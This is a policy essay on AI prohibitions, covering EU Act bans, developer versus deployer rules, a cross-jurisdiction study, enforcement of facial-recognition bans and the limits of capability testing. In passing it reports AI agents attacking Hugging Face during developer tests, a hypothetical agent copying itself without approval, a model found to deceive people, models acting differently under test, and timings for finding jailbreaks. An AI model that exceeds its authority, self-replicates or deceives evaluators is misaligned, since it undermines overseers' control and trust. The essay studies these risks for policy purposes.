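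The European Commission thinks this ban may already cover the most harmful therapy chatbots and addictive designs. It may also cover AI systems intended for scams, but only if the financial harm is significant and there is a plausible causal link between the harm and the AI. If a pensioner sent €20,000 to a criminal who used AI to imitate a grandchild's voice, an investigator would need evidence that the voice helped persuade the pensioner, who might also have received convincing emails. Testing the software before release could not provide that evidence.

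### Could the same rule cover malware and weapons?

Under a general version of the safeguards test, nobody may release a system that can reproducibly cause a particular harm unless it has adequate safeguards against that harm. Autonomous weapons fit this rule well, with human approval as the safeguard. Manipulation fits more loosely, because the capability is persuasion, which is usually harmless. Face scraping fits worst, because collecting pictures from websites is an ordinary ability. The banned systems lack any limit on whose faces they collect.

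One EU government suggested banning AI made for creating or spreading malware, a ban that would have tested only a system's purpose. The European Commission considered and rejected the idea because EU cybersecurity law and a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems seemed to cover the risk. The directive already requires countries to criminalise supplying software designed mainly for such attacks, if the supplier intends that use, so another rule about purpose would add little. A test of the system's safeguards would add more, because it would also cover a general coding model that writes working malware for anyone who asks.

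For weapons uplift, the rule might forbid releasing a model that reproducibly gives novices meaningful help with a biological weapon, unless adequate safeguards block that help. This would be stricter than the EU's code of practice, under which developers assess the risk but decide for themselves how much of it to accept. But it would be more permissive than an absolute capability red line, because vaccine researchers could still use a capable model. Testers would not have to measure uplift precisely, because they could concentrate on safeguards once it was clear that a model's capabilities were dangerous.

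The main difficulty is how much failure the word "adequate" would allow. Filters that stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts would prevent nearly all deepfakes, and each failure, however cruel, usually harms one person. Suppose that 100 would-be attackers each made 50 attempts to get a crucial piece of advice about a pathogen. With the same filters, the chance that at least one attempt would succeed is

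1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3%

An attacker who got one piece of advice would still have to do the laboratory work to make a weapon. But a regulator would want a far lower failure rate. By the 3/n rule, showing that the rate was below one in a million would take about 3 million attempts with no successes. Software could make the attempts, but an expert would have to check the answers for dangerous information about pathogens, while almost anyone could check images for nudity.

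The duty to correct misuse would also be less effective for advice about pathogens, because an attacker who gets useful advice won't report it, whereas a woman who finds a fake nude of herself can.

The EU's wording would need two changes before it could be used for weapons. It would have to apply before release, because thieves could steal a dangerous model that its developer was keeping in-house. It would also have to drop the allowance for significant technical modification, or a developer could legally publish a model whose safeguards a skilled group could remove. Authorities can pursue whoever removed the safeguards to make deepfakes, but it would be too late to do so after a pandemic had started. If determined retraining could remove any safeguard, the revised rule would ban every downloadable model with the dangerous capability, but developers could still offer equally capable models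 from their own servers.

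## Whether to bind deployers or developers

The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes binds both developers and deployers, but most proposals put the main burden on one or the other. The choice depends largely on whether the danger comes from the model itself or from how someone uses it.

### The case for binding deployers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the danger usually lies in what somebody does with a model. *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a malicious link or attachment. The email might say only that a project deadline is close and that the details are attached. A language model that writes the email never sees the attachment, so it cannot distinguish the criminal from a manager with a real deadline. The developer could prevent this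 misuse only by making the model refuse to write emails.

Disinformation poses the same problem. Someone who wants to discourage vaccination can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. This may work better than spreading falsehoods, since the essay cites research in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. Someone making a biological weapon would mostly ask ordinary questions about synthetic biology, so a model that could never help a bioterrorist would have to refuse to help bioengineers too.

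If the model lacks the information that separates good uses from bad ones, most of the defences have to be at the points attacks pass through. Against phishing, that means email filters and browsers that block malicious websites. Against biological weapons, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. These defences work whichever model the attacker used, or if they used none.

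Narayanan and Kapoor extended the argument to regulation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They rank those who control AI from the most central to the least: governments, model developers, application developers, deployers and end users. They usually want control at the least central level possible. A developer cannot foresee every setting in which people will use a general-purpose model. One flaw in a model can also affect thousands of products that rely on it, much as worms spread in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. They therefore think regulators are right to concentrate on use rather than development.

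This argument supports rules on use, but not necessarily bans. The two also warn against labelling whole fields such as hiring or insurance "high-risk", because the tasks within them range from deciding people's applications to scanning documents. The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work mostly avoids that mistake because it specifies both a task and a setting.

Narayanan and Kapoor's most recent statement is *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute as a reply to the writer Derek Thompson. Thompson had argued that AI can develop dangerous abilities its developers do not know about, and that this justifies extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies can release. They object that such limits restrict toolmakers because of crimes other people might commit. They cite a 1995 US bill, introduced after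 the Oklahoma City bombing, whose first draft would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

### The case for binding developers

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or the setting, and that choosing between them takes careful judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allow exceptions. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so they want developers to train models to refuse to make it. They originally included sexual deepfakes too, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model has no information about whether the person pictured consented. They still think it is worthwhile for a developer to block all nudes, though they don't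 think the same of blocking all emails.

A limit on the model can make sense even when the model lacks context, if the harm is bad enough and the lost uses matter little. Suppose 10 million people ask for a work email and 10,000 of them are criminals. Refusing them all would turn away 999 honest people for every criminal. Now suppose 10,000 people ask how to make a particular virus more infectious, and 10 of them are planning an attack. The ratio is the same, but refusing could prevent a pandemic, and the 9,990 honest researchers could apply for access to a specialised model.

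Schwab and colleagues note that whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning. The developer, not the deployer, decides what goes into the original training. Testing before release can also prevent misuse that a ban on use could only punish.

A rule for developers might also protect people in other countries. Schwab and colleagues cite two views on this. One is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, so strict European rules would do little for people in Kenya, for example. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice change the model itself, and few companies would pay to maintain a different model for each market.

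The break-in at Hugging Face is a problem for the view that rules should concentrate on deployers, because OpenAI's agents attacked during OpenAI's own tests, before any customer was involved. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that organisations would test a system in less critical settings before trusting it with important decisions, and would shut down one that misbehaved, but here the testing itself caused the damage. The incident does support their case for defences outside the model, since Hugging Face locked out the last of the agents without OpenAI's help.

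Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should still bear some responsibility. They would require companies that host models to monitor and report misuse, and they think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the cost of harmful uses, since they profit from the beneficial ones. In their 2026 essay, they also accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that protecting society without such restrictions requires action by far more people. Congress would have to provide money, agencies would have to cooperate, and schools, hospitals and power companies would have to repair their systems. They admit that the US government is not known for being good at this. This is a serious weakness in their position, because these defences cannot stop attacks until they are built.

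### How many parties there are to watch

Only a few companies train the most capable models, so they can reach agreement faster than thousands of employers could. On a Saturday in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei has since set out five things that AI legislation should include.

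Governments can also reach a developer quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Anthropic said it could comply in time only by disabling access for every customer. Global access to Fable 5 returned nineteen days later. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* (2026) points out that the United States has no clear, public process for such restrictions. The order showed that a government can do a lot by instructing a single company, but also that many people can lose a useful tool as a result.

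The advantage of having few developers to watch disappears once people can download a model. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100,000 people download one and 50,000 employers in England and Wales might use it to read their staff's emotions. By comparison, England and Wales have 43 territorial police forces.

| Who a rule would have to reach | Model on the developer's servers | Downloadable model |
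|---|---|---|
| Anyone able to remove the model's safeguards | 1 developer | Up to 100,000 people, mostly unknown |
| Employers that might read emotions with it | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Police forces that might recognise faces with it | 43 | 43 |

After the model's release, a ban on police use still applies to the same 43 forces, which are easy to identify. A ban on making weapons is harder to enforce, because any of the 100,000 people with the model might be planning an attack. Supporters of capability red lines therefore want the rule to apply while only the developer has the model.

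That period may be short. Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap between the best models and what is publicly available at a few months at most, and expect further advances to make limits on access harder to enforce. The policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox, may be extremely expensive when a company first develops it but quickly becomes cheaper and spreads. If training a model with that ability cost $1 billion and the cost halved every year, it would be about $31 million after five years and about $1 million after ten, which thousands of organisations could afford.

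On these assumptions, a limit on developers mainly delays dangerous capabilities. The International Center for Law & Economics's *You Can't Export Control the Future* predicts that AI security will end up looking more like fraud prevention than nuclear non-proliferation. A delay of a few months would still help a hospital that used it to repair its software, but would be worth little if nobody used it to prepare.

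### What twenty jurisdictions have prohibited

Schwab and colleagues provide the fullest record of what lawmakers have chosen. They searched laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills in 19 countries and the EU for rules relevant to general-purpose AI, up to 30 July 2026. They found 127 prohibitions. Of these, 90 target a use, 24 target a capability and 13 target an outcome, meaning a harmful result whatever the design or intention.

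About half of the use prohibitions (roughly 45) are in binding law, compared with about 5 of the 24 capability prohibitions. The United Arab Emirates, Australia and India account for 19 of those 24. More than half of the use prohibitions are from the EU, Brazil and Taiwan.

The 127 prohibitions cluster around manipulation, children's safety and human rights. Only one covers chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and none covers offensive cyber capabilities. None sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect. The EU and South Korea base other duties on the amount of computation used in training, but Korea's threshold is ten times the EU's.

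In addition, 56% of the 127 prohibitions do not specify who would notice a breach. Among the rest, over half leave the regulated party to monitor itself, and 30% do not assign monitoring to anyone. Only 14% of them, or about eight prohibitions, assign it to somebody else, such as the police in Taiwan or the official who runs an election in Singapore.

Absolute bans most often lack a means of detection, with 27 of 39 specifying none. They tend to be in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints, ordinary policing or damage to a company's reputation. Conditional bans are mostly part of regulatory systems that already have supervisors. Omitting a means of detection is not always a defect, since laws against murder don't specify how murders will be discovered. The omission matters more for a capability ban, because if nobody has misused a dangerous model, there is no victim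 to complain.

Even governments worried about the same danger have written very different rules. The study found four wordings for loss of control. The last column shows the evidence each wording would probably require.

| Source | Rule | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Emirati ethics documents | AI must not autonomously hurt or deceive people | What the system did |
| New South Wales AI Assessment Framework | Limits on self-replication and a real-time kill switch | The system's design and controls |
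| India's AI Governance Guidelines | A human must approve autonomous critical actions | Approval records |
| EU code of practice | A developer must not proceed if the risk is unacceptable | The developer's risk assessment |

An agent that manages a company's servers might make an unapproved copy of itself without harming or deceiving anyone. This would not breach the Emirati wording, but it could exceed the limit in New South Wales. In India, the outcome would depend on whether copying counts as a critical action, and under the EU code, on what the developer had concluded before going ahead. The four also differ in whom they address. The New South Wales framework is mandatory for state agencies, which are deployers, while the EU code applies to developers that have signed it. There is therefore no common national rule for a treaty to adopt.

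### Why use prohibitions are more common

These numbers record lawmakers' choices and don't measure which kind of prohibition works better. By the study's definition, none of the 20 jurisdictions hosts a leading AI developer, so each has to govern models from companies "it cannot license or tax". Each can more easily regulate the banks, employers, online platforms and government departments that use those models. Anton Leicht, a critic of these countries' AI policies whom Schwab and colleagues cite, thinks the countries should focus on deployment for this reason, and most of their rules already do.

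Where a country already has a criminal law on sexual images of children, legislators can extend it to AI-generated images with a short amendment, but a ban on a dangerous capability usually needs a new definition, a new test and perhaps a new regulator.

The study leaves out the United States and China, where most of the companies that a capability ban would bind are based, so it excludes California's SB 53. It does not cover military or national security rules, which might include some of the missing bans on weapons and cyberattacks. Because it covers only rules relevant to general-purpose AI, it probably misses many bans on uses of narrower systems.

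The researchers recorded what the rules say, not whether anyone obeys or enforces them. They generally made one record for each section of a document, so a law that spreads its bans across many sections adds more to the total than one that groups them together. A rule's legal status can also be a misleading guide to its force. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", although it is not legally binding. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance risks losing its licence.

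The study is a working paper that relied on AI-assisted translation for documents in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean. One of its five authors, Caio Machado, is from The Future Society, which co-leads the Global Call for AI Red Lines and so has an interest in showing that capability bans are scarce. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction, which reduces the concern about bias, but classifying a prohibition as a use ban or a capability ban still takes judgement. Even if every classification is right, five or so binding capability bans are too few to show whether such bans prevent more harm than use bans.

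## How bans on uses are monitored and enforced

A facial recognition search takes a few seconds at a computer, so outsiders cannot tell by watching a police force whether it is obeying a ban. Official records, lawsuits and regulators' investigations have revealed most known breaches, although journalists found the problem first in several of the best-known cases.

### Records in San Francisco, Austin and New Orleans

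San Francisco's 2019 ban on facial recognition prohibits city departments from running the software and from using information from searches that others carry out. A department that receives such information without asking for it has not broken the law, but it must log the event in its annual surveillance report.

It can be hard to tell whether police requested a facial recognition search or only received the results. In 2020 the San Francisco Chronicle reported on a gun case in which the police had sent other agencies a bulletin with a suspect's picture. A regional intelligence centre ran the picture through facial recognition and sent back a name. The police said they had not requested a search, but circulating a photograph of an unidentified man has much the same effect.

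The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies for at least five facial recognition searches since the city's ban. The police had listed the searches in a summary for the city's Board of Supervisors and said that none had produced a match. In Austin, Texas, which banned facial recognition in 2020, officers had received the results of at least 13 searches from police in nearby Leander. The newspaper learned of those through public-records requests and confidential sources. In one case, an Austin officer confirmed that Leander's photographs showed the right man, and prosecutors charged the man with aggravated assault.

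San Francisco's reporting worked to the extent that the searches appeared in an official document. The evidence from Austin was in messages between officers, which the public would probably never have seen if a reporter had not looked for them. But when the police force bound by a ban keeps the log, the log depends on officers recording their own breaches. An agency that runs a search for another force has less reason to hide it, so a stronger law would require every agency with the software to publish how many searches it ran for others, and for whom. A state could pass such a law, but a city cannot impose that duty on its neighbours.

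New Orleans had stricter reporting rules, but the breach there was more serious. Its 2022 ordinance let police use facial recognition only to look for specific suspects in violent crimes. Officers had to send each picture to a state centre, where trained examiners compared the faces, and the department had to report its searches to the city council. The reports were useful for a while, and in 2023 Politico used the city's records to show that the searches had led to very few arrests.

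Meanwhile, the police were getting live facial recognition matches from Project NOLA, a private non-profit group. Its network of more than 200 cameras with facial recognition compared passers-by with a watchlist and sent alerts to officers' phones. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that the alerts had gone on for two years and contributed to at least 34 arrests, none of which appeared in the mandatory reports to the council. The police superintendent had paused the alerts in April, while the newspaper was investigating.

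The ordinance required a record of each search that officers requested, but officers received automatic alerts without requesting a search. Public-records laws generally do not cover private groups, so the most complete log of the matches belonged to an organisation with no duty to disclose it. After the story came out, council members considered an ordinance that would have legalised live matching, so exposure can lead lawmakers to consider relaxing a rule as well as enforcing it.

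### Who can sue

A lawsuit can make a police force hand over records it would not release voluntarily, but the plaintiff must be entitled to sue. In US federal courts, plaintiffs need "standing", which means they must show that the defendant caused them a concrete injury that the court can remedy.

Robert Williams could easily show that facial recognition had harmed him. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested him in front of his wife and two young daughters on suspicion of stealing watches, and held him for about 30 hours. Software had matched a blurred image from a shop camera to an old driving-licence photograph of him. Detroit settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and agreed to change its rules. Its police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a facial recognition match, or on a match and a photo line-up without independent evidence. The line-up rule addresses Wessler's worry that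 witnesses will pick the lookalike the software found.

Detroit also agreed to audit cases since 2017 in which officers used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. The city had no ban, so the lawsuit led to limits on police that its politicians had not passed.

Angela Lipps and Robert Dillon, whose wrongful arrests led to new suits in 2026, also have obvious injuries. Lipps wants $10 million, more than 30 times what Williams received. A payout close to that would give cities and their insurers a strong reason to demand better checks. But these suits are about the arrests, not the searches. If the police had run the same search but caught the mistake before arresting her, Lipps would have had nothing to sue over and would probably not have known about the search.

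Somebody who merely walks past a camera is in a much weaker position to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs could not challenge secret surveillance because they could not prove that the government had intercepted their communications. People who object to live facial recognition face the same difficulty if the police do not disclose whom they scanned.

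Even a victim of a practice may be unable to get a court to stop it. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop could seek damages, but not an order against chokeholds, because he could not show that officers were likely to choke him again. Williams might have met the same objection if he had asked a judge to rewrite Detroit's rules, but he obtained changes to them by settling.

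Legislators can remove part of this obstacle by giving people a right to sue over the breach itself. The best example is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face. Anyone whose rights a company violates can claim $1,000 for a negligent breach or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court ruled that claimants do not have to show any further harm.

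Small claims like these can add up to large sums. In 2023 the court decided that each fingerprint scan counted as a separate violation, and the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion for scanning the fingerprints of about 9,500 employees. Legislators changed the law a year later so that each person can recover only once. At $1,000 each, 9,500 employees would now receive $9.5 million, which is still enough for a company to take seriously.

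Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, a state law about consent, played a large part in restricting Clearview AI's database of scraped faces. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups, Clearview agreed not to give most private companies and individuals anywhere in the United States access to the database, which in effect banned them from using it. It also agreed not to sell access to police in Illinois for five years.

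In a separate class action, Clearview could not afford to pay damages to everyone in its database, so in March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave the class a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the time. The people in the database now benefit if Clearview grows. More than 20 state attorneys general objected, partly because the settlement did not stop the company from doing what the plaintiffs had sued over.

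The Illinois law does not apply to state or local government, which is a large gap for people who want to ban police facial recognition. The federal moratorium bill would fill a similar gap for federal agencies by letting individuals sue them, although a plaintiff in federal court would still have to show a concrete injury.

The EU AI Act relies much more on regulators. Anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act can complain to the national authority, even if they have not been harmed. But the Act does not give complainants damages or let them take over the case if the authority does nothing.

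### Rite Aid and Clearview

Regulators can demand a company's records without waiting for a victim to sue, but they tend to act late. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of its shops from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of theft. Reuters exposed the programme in July 2020, and Rite Aid switched it off. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, did not bring its case until December 2023.

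According to the FTC, employees acting on false matches followed customers, told them to leave, called the police and searched an 11-year-old girl. In one five-day period, the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single person in over 130 shops from New York to Seattle. Nobody could have visited all those shops in that time, so most of the alerts must have been wrong, as anyone who checked the log would have realised.

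No federal law prohibited face matching in shops. The FTC relied on its general power to act against unfair business practices and on a 2010 order that Rite Aid had accepted after a data security case. Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years and to delete the pictures and any algorithms built from them. It paid no fine. The chain was already bankrupt when it agreed to the ban, and it closed its last shops in October 2025, before the ban expired. Other retailers may still have taken the ban as a warning, but it did nothing for customers whom staff had already accused.

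European regulators fined Clearview heavily under data protection law, before the AI Act prohibited untargeted face scraping.

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for failing to comply | May 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

European authorities' fines against Clearview come to €95.7 million. The company has no office in the EU and disputes that European law applies to it. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, saying the company had ignored the European decisions. No authority had announced by then that it had collected the money. American courts do not usually enforce other countries' penalties, so the AI Act's higher maximum fine would make little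 difference to a company with no assets in Europe to seize.

Regulators can enforce a ban more easily against the customers who deploy an AI system than against its developer. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the country's police about €250,000 because officers had used Clearview's facial recognition software without authorisation. A Swedish police force cannot move abroad or ignore a Swedish regulator. This is a good reason for bans to bind deployers as well as developers, even when the developer seems more to blame.

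### Myndoor and stress in chat messages

In May 2026 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, applied the EU's ban on workplace emotion recognition to a product that analyses text. Myndoor, a start-up near Milan, makes a plug-in for the workplace chat services Slack and Microsoft Teams. According to PPC Land, employees choose whether to switch it on, and it checks the wording of their messages for signs of stress. The company deletes the messages afterwards. Employers cannot see individual scores but can get a weekly report on their staff as a whole if at least 10 people use the plug-in.

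The Garante worried that an employer might work out who was stressed. Suppose the report gives an average score, which is 40 for ten employees one week and 44 the next, after an eleventh has joined. If the first ten employees' scores have not changed, they still add up to 400, and the new total is 484, so the newcomer scored 84. In practice everybody's score would vary, but an employer that knew who had joined and saw a sudden jump could make a good guess.

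Only one company had ever received a report, and that company did not have the information needed to identify anyone. The Garante therefore found insufficient evidence of a breach and issued a warning rather than a fine. It told Myndoor to make it technically impossible for employers to obtain this information, even indirectly, since a promise in a contract would not be enough.

The warning cites Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, although the European Commission's guidelines exclude written text from that ban because they do not count it as biometric data. The Act's definition of biometric data, which the Danish regulator Digitaliseringsstyrelsen quotes in its guidance, does include data about "behavioural" characteristics, and how somebody writes is arguably one of those. But the Myndoor plug-in looked for stress in what people wrote. In the Commission's view, software uses biometric data when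 it infers emotion from the way a person types, but not when it infers it from the words.

The Myndoor case does not settle the dispute, because the Garante's formal warning did not depend on it. The warning rests on data protection law and on Italian rules that stop employers from collecting information irrelevant to the job, with the AI Act as support. The Garante was also not the authority to settle the dispute, since a September 2025 Italian law gave supervision of the AI Act mainly to the national agencies for cybersecurity and digital government.

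The distinction between sound and text matters to call centres, which often monitor both. Fisher (2026), in *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?*, points out that the ban could affect tools that score an agent's tone or flag stress. On the Commission's reading, an employer would break the law by using AI to detect irritation in a recording of a call, but not in the transcript. An inspector would have to find out whether the software analyses the recording, the transcript or both, as many products do.

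The Garante opened its inquiry after press reports, inspected the company in June 2025 and adopted its decision eleven months later. That is a long time for a product whose reports had one corporate customer, but the Garante did rule on an employer's monitoring tool before anyone had shown that it had hurt an employee.

### Denmark's first inspections

Denmark has gone furthest in setting up supervision of Article 5. Its parliament passed the first national law implementing the AI Act on 8 May 2025, according to PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation legislation*. In September 2026 the country's digital regulator, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited practices. The industries it inspected appear to have included telemarketing, which would be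 a sensible place to start because telemarketing companies record their employees' voices all day and have an obvious reason to measure enthusiasm.

The Danish law divides the prohibitions between authorities, as Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5* (2025) explains.

| Prohibited practice | Danish authority |
|---|---|
| Manipulation, exploiting vulnerabilities, social scoring, face scraping, emotion recognition | Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, the digital regulator |
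| Predicting that an individual will commit a crime; inferring sensitive traits from biometric data | Datatilsynet, the data protection authority |
| Any of these in the administration of the courts | Domstolsstyrelsen, the court administration |
| Live facial recognition by police | None, because Denmark's opt-out from EU justice policy means the ban does not apply there |

In Denmark, when a court uses AI in deciding cases, the court itself rules on whether the use is legal, and the parties can appeal to a higher court, according to the legal text on Retsinformation, the country's official law database. The list of supervisors predates the ban on sexual deepfakes, so a separate decision was needed about who would supervise that ban.

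This division puts most of the businesses that can be inspected under one regulator. That regulator can also act against the police if they break a prohibition it supervises, such as the one on face scraping. But Denmark's opt-out exempts the police from the ban on live facial recognition and from parts of the bans on predicting crime and inferring sensitive traits. Danish inspections will therefore reveal little about whether the police use AI in those ways.

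Even Denmark's law covered only Article 5 of the Act. Parliament was expected to amend it as other rules took effect, according to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). The government introduced a bill to do so, but it lapsed when the country held an election in March 2026. When the rules on labelling deepfakes and chatbots began to apply in August, no Danish authority was responsible for them. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's data ethics council, criticised the lack of a proper way to complain about unlabelled deepfakes, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

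### The state of enforcement elsewhere in the EU

To enforce the prohibitions in Article 5, a country needs a law that gives an authority its powers, and an authority with enough staff to use them. Denmark has shown that it has both. Finland's supervision law took effect at the start of 2026, Italy has named its authorities, and Spain set up a dedicated AI agency well before the prohibitions applied. Training people to inspect software is much harder than naming an authority, and the Danish inspections are the clearest evidence so far that any country has done it for Article 5.

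Many EU governments missed the August 2025 deadline for designating their authorities, and the process was still going on in May 2026. EU governments told the European Commission that they lacked the practical experience and concrete cases to judge whether the prohibitions worked. A company that broke one of the original bans in the first 18 months could reasonably have expected to go unpunished in most of the EU.

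As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have imposed a fine under Article 5. Some websites have reported such fines, but without a regulator's decision to support the claim. In October, Computerworld's *Her er de alvorlige AI-incidents* (2026) reported that two serious incidents under EU review could become the first big test of the AI Act as a whole. The Commission had refused to say which incidents had prompted an extraordinary meeting on AI safety. Outsiders therefore cannot judge enforcement by published decisions alone, because there may be unannounced investigations.

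There may have been no fines because companies withdrew their illegal products when the ban took effect, or because authorities did not look for violations. Random inspections would help show which explanation is right. If a regulator inspected 100 call centres chosen at random and found emotion recognition in none, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all call centres were using it. Inspections prompted by complaints cannot support that conclusion, since employees who don't know about the software won't complain about it.

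### When a fine deters

The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the transparency rules it is €15 million or 3%, according to Ad Hoc News. A company that cares only about money will obey the ban if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that an authority catches it, F is the fine, and G is what the company gains by breaking the law. The company therefore obeys if p is greater than G/F.

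Small and medium-sized companies pay at most the lower of the two amounts, which greatly changes the result. The turnovers and gains in this table are invented.

| Company | Annual turnover | Gain from breaking the ban | Maximum fine | Chance of being caught needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | €2 million | €50,000 | €140,000 | 36% |
| Call-centre company | €200 million | €1 million | €35 million | 3% |
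| Multinational | €10 billion | €50 million | €700 million | 7% |

If a regulator catches one offender in 20 and imposes the maximum fine, it would deter the call-centre company but not the start-up. The multinational would also take the risk, but only by a narrow margin. The start-up has the weakest reason to obey, and new kinds of monitoring software often come from start-ups. The lower cap on their fines prevents an honest mistake from destroying the business, but the authorities then have to catch a much larger share of offenders to deter them.

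Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank about €700,000. If the call-centre company expected a fine of that size, it would profit from breaking the ban even if it were certain to be caught, because it gains €1 million a year from the breach. If the breach went unnoticed for three years, the gain would be €3 million, while the fine might stay the same.

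Authorities must also be able to collect. If they can recover only a fraction q of the fine, the condition becomes

p × q × F > G

Clearview's practices were widely known, so detection was almost certain, but regulators appear to have collected almost none of the fines they imposed. Raising the fine from €20 million to €35 million does not help when the company pays hardly any of it.

Breaking a ban can bring costs that matter more than the fine. An authority can order a company to stop the banned use, which makes the software worthless to the company, and customers may leave when they read about the case. An employer that buys an illegal tool also has to replace it and may face claims from its staff under other laws. These costs probably explain why many companies obey rules that nobody has yet enforced against them.

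Fines deter the police least. The AI Act lets each country decide whether, and how far, its authorities can fine public bodies, and a fine on a police force moves money from one public account to another. Officers do not pay it themselves, and they do not profit from a banned search in a way a regulator could measure. The risk of losing a case may deter them more. The federal moratorium bill would bar illegally obtained information from court, so an officer who used a banned search could lose the conviction it was meant to secure. This works only if the defence finds out about the search, and officers can hide it by crediting the identification to a witness or a tip.

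## How capability limits are verified and enforced

A regulator enforcing a use ban has to find out what somebody did with an AI system, whereas enforcing a capability red line means finding out what a model can do, which even its developer may not know. The main evidence comes from capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do a specific dangerous thing.

### What a test can prove

If a model breaks into a guarded computer during a test, it can do so, and another team can repeat the test to rule out a mistake. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the testers may have written poor instructions, allowed too few attempts, left out a useful tool or stopped when the model refused. Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them.

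Whether testers find a jailbreak depends heavily on how long they look, so a short test can miss one that a longer test would find. AISI's 2025 trends report compared two models released six months apart. Experts took about 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that reliably defeated the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to find one for the second.

A model may also pass a test it failed months earlier because somebody has written better software around it. Tom Davidson and colleagues found in 2023 that most of the cheap improvements they examined, such as better prompts and access to tools, raised a model's scores by more than training it with five times the computing power would have.

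How reassuring a failed test is depends on the testers' skill. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and let s be the chance that the testers would bring it out if it did. If the model fails, the probability that it has the ability anyway is

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

The table starts from an even chance that the model has the ability.

| Chance that the testers would bring the ability out | Chance that the model has it despite failing |
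|---|---|
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 5% |
| 99% | 1% |

Nobody knows with any precision how likely testers are to find a dangerous capability that a model has. Researchers can estimate this by training a model to hide an ability behind a password and asking a second team to find it, but an ability hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to find than one nobody knew about. Adding more teams helps only if they try different methods.

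### Who tests, and who can stop a release

| Tester | How it gets access | What it can do about a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | It owns the model | Fix the model, delay it or release it anyway |
| METR, Apollo Research | The developer agrees | Advise the developer, and publish within agreed terms |
| British and American government institutes | The developer agrees | Advise the developer and their own governments |
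| EU AI Office | It can demand access | Restrict the model in the EU or fine the developer |

Developers do most of the testing, even though they want to sell the model. They have access to it from the start of training and can retrain it not to refuse requests, which gives a more accurate picture of its abilities.

Outside evaluators usually get less time. METR had about four weeks to test OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. Three months earlier, Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, had advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, even inside the company. Apollo had found that the model deceived people too often. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version. The advice may well have helped, but Anthropic was free to ignore it.

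Government institutes such as AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also rely on companies' permission to test unreleased models. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the 20 jurisdictions they studied lacked the power to act on its results, and that only the EU had a binding rule requiring developers to evaluate their models.

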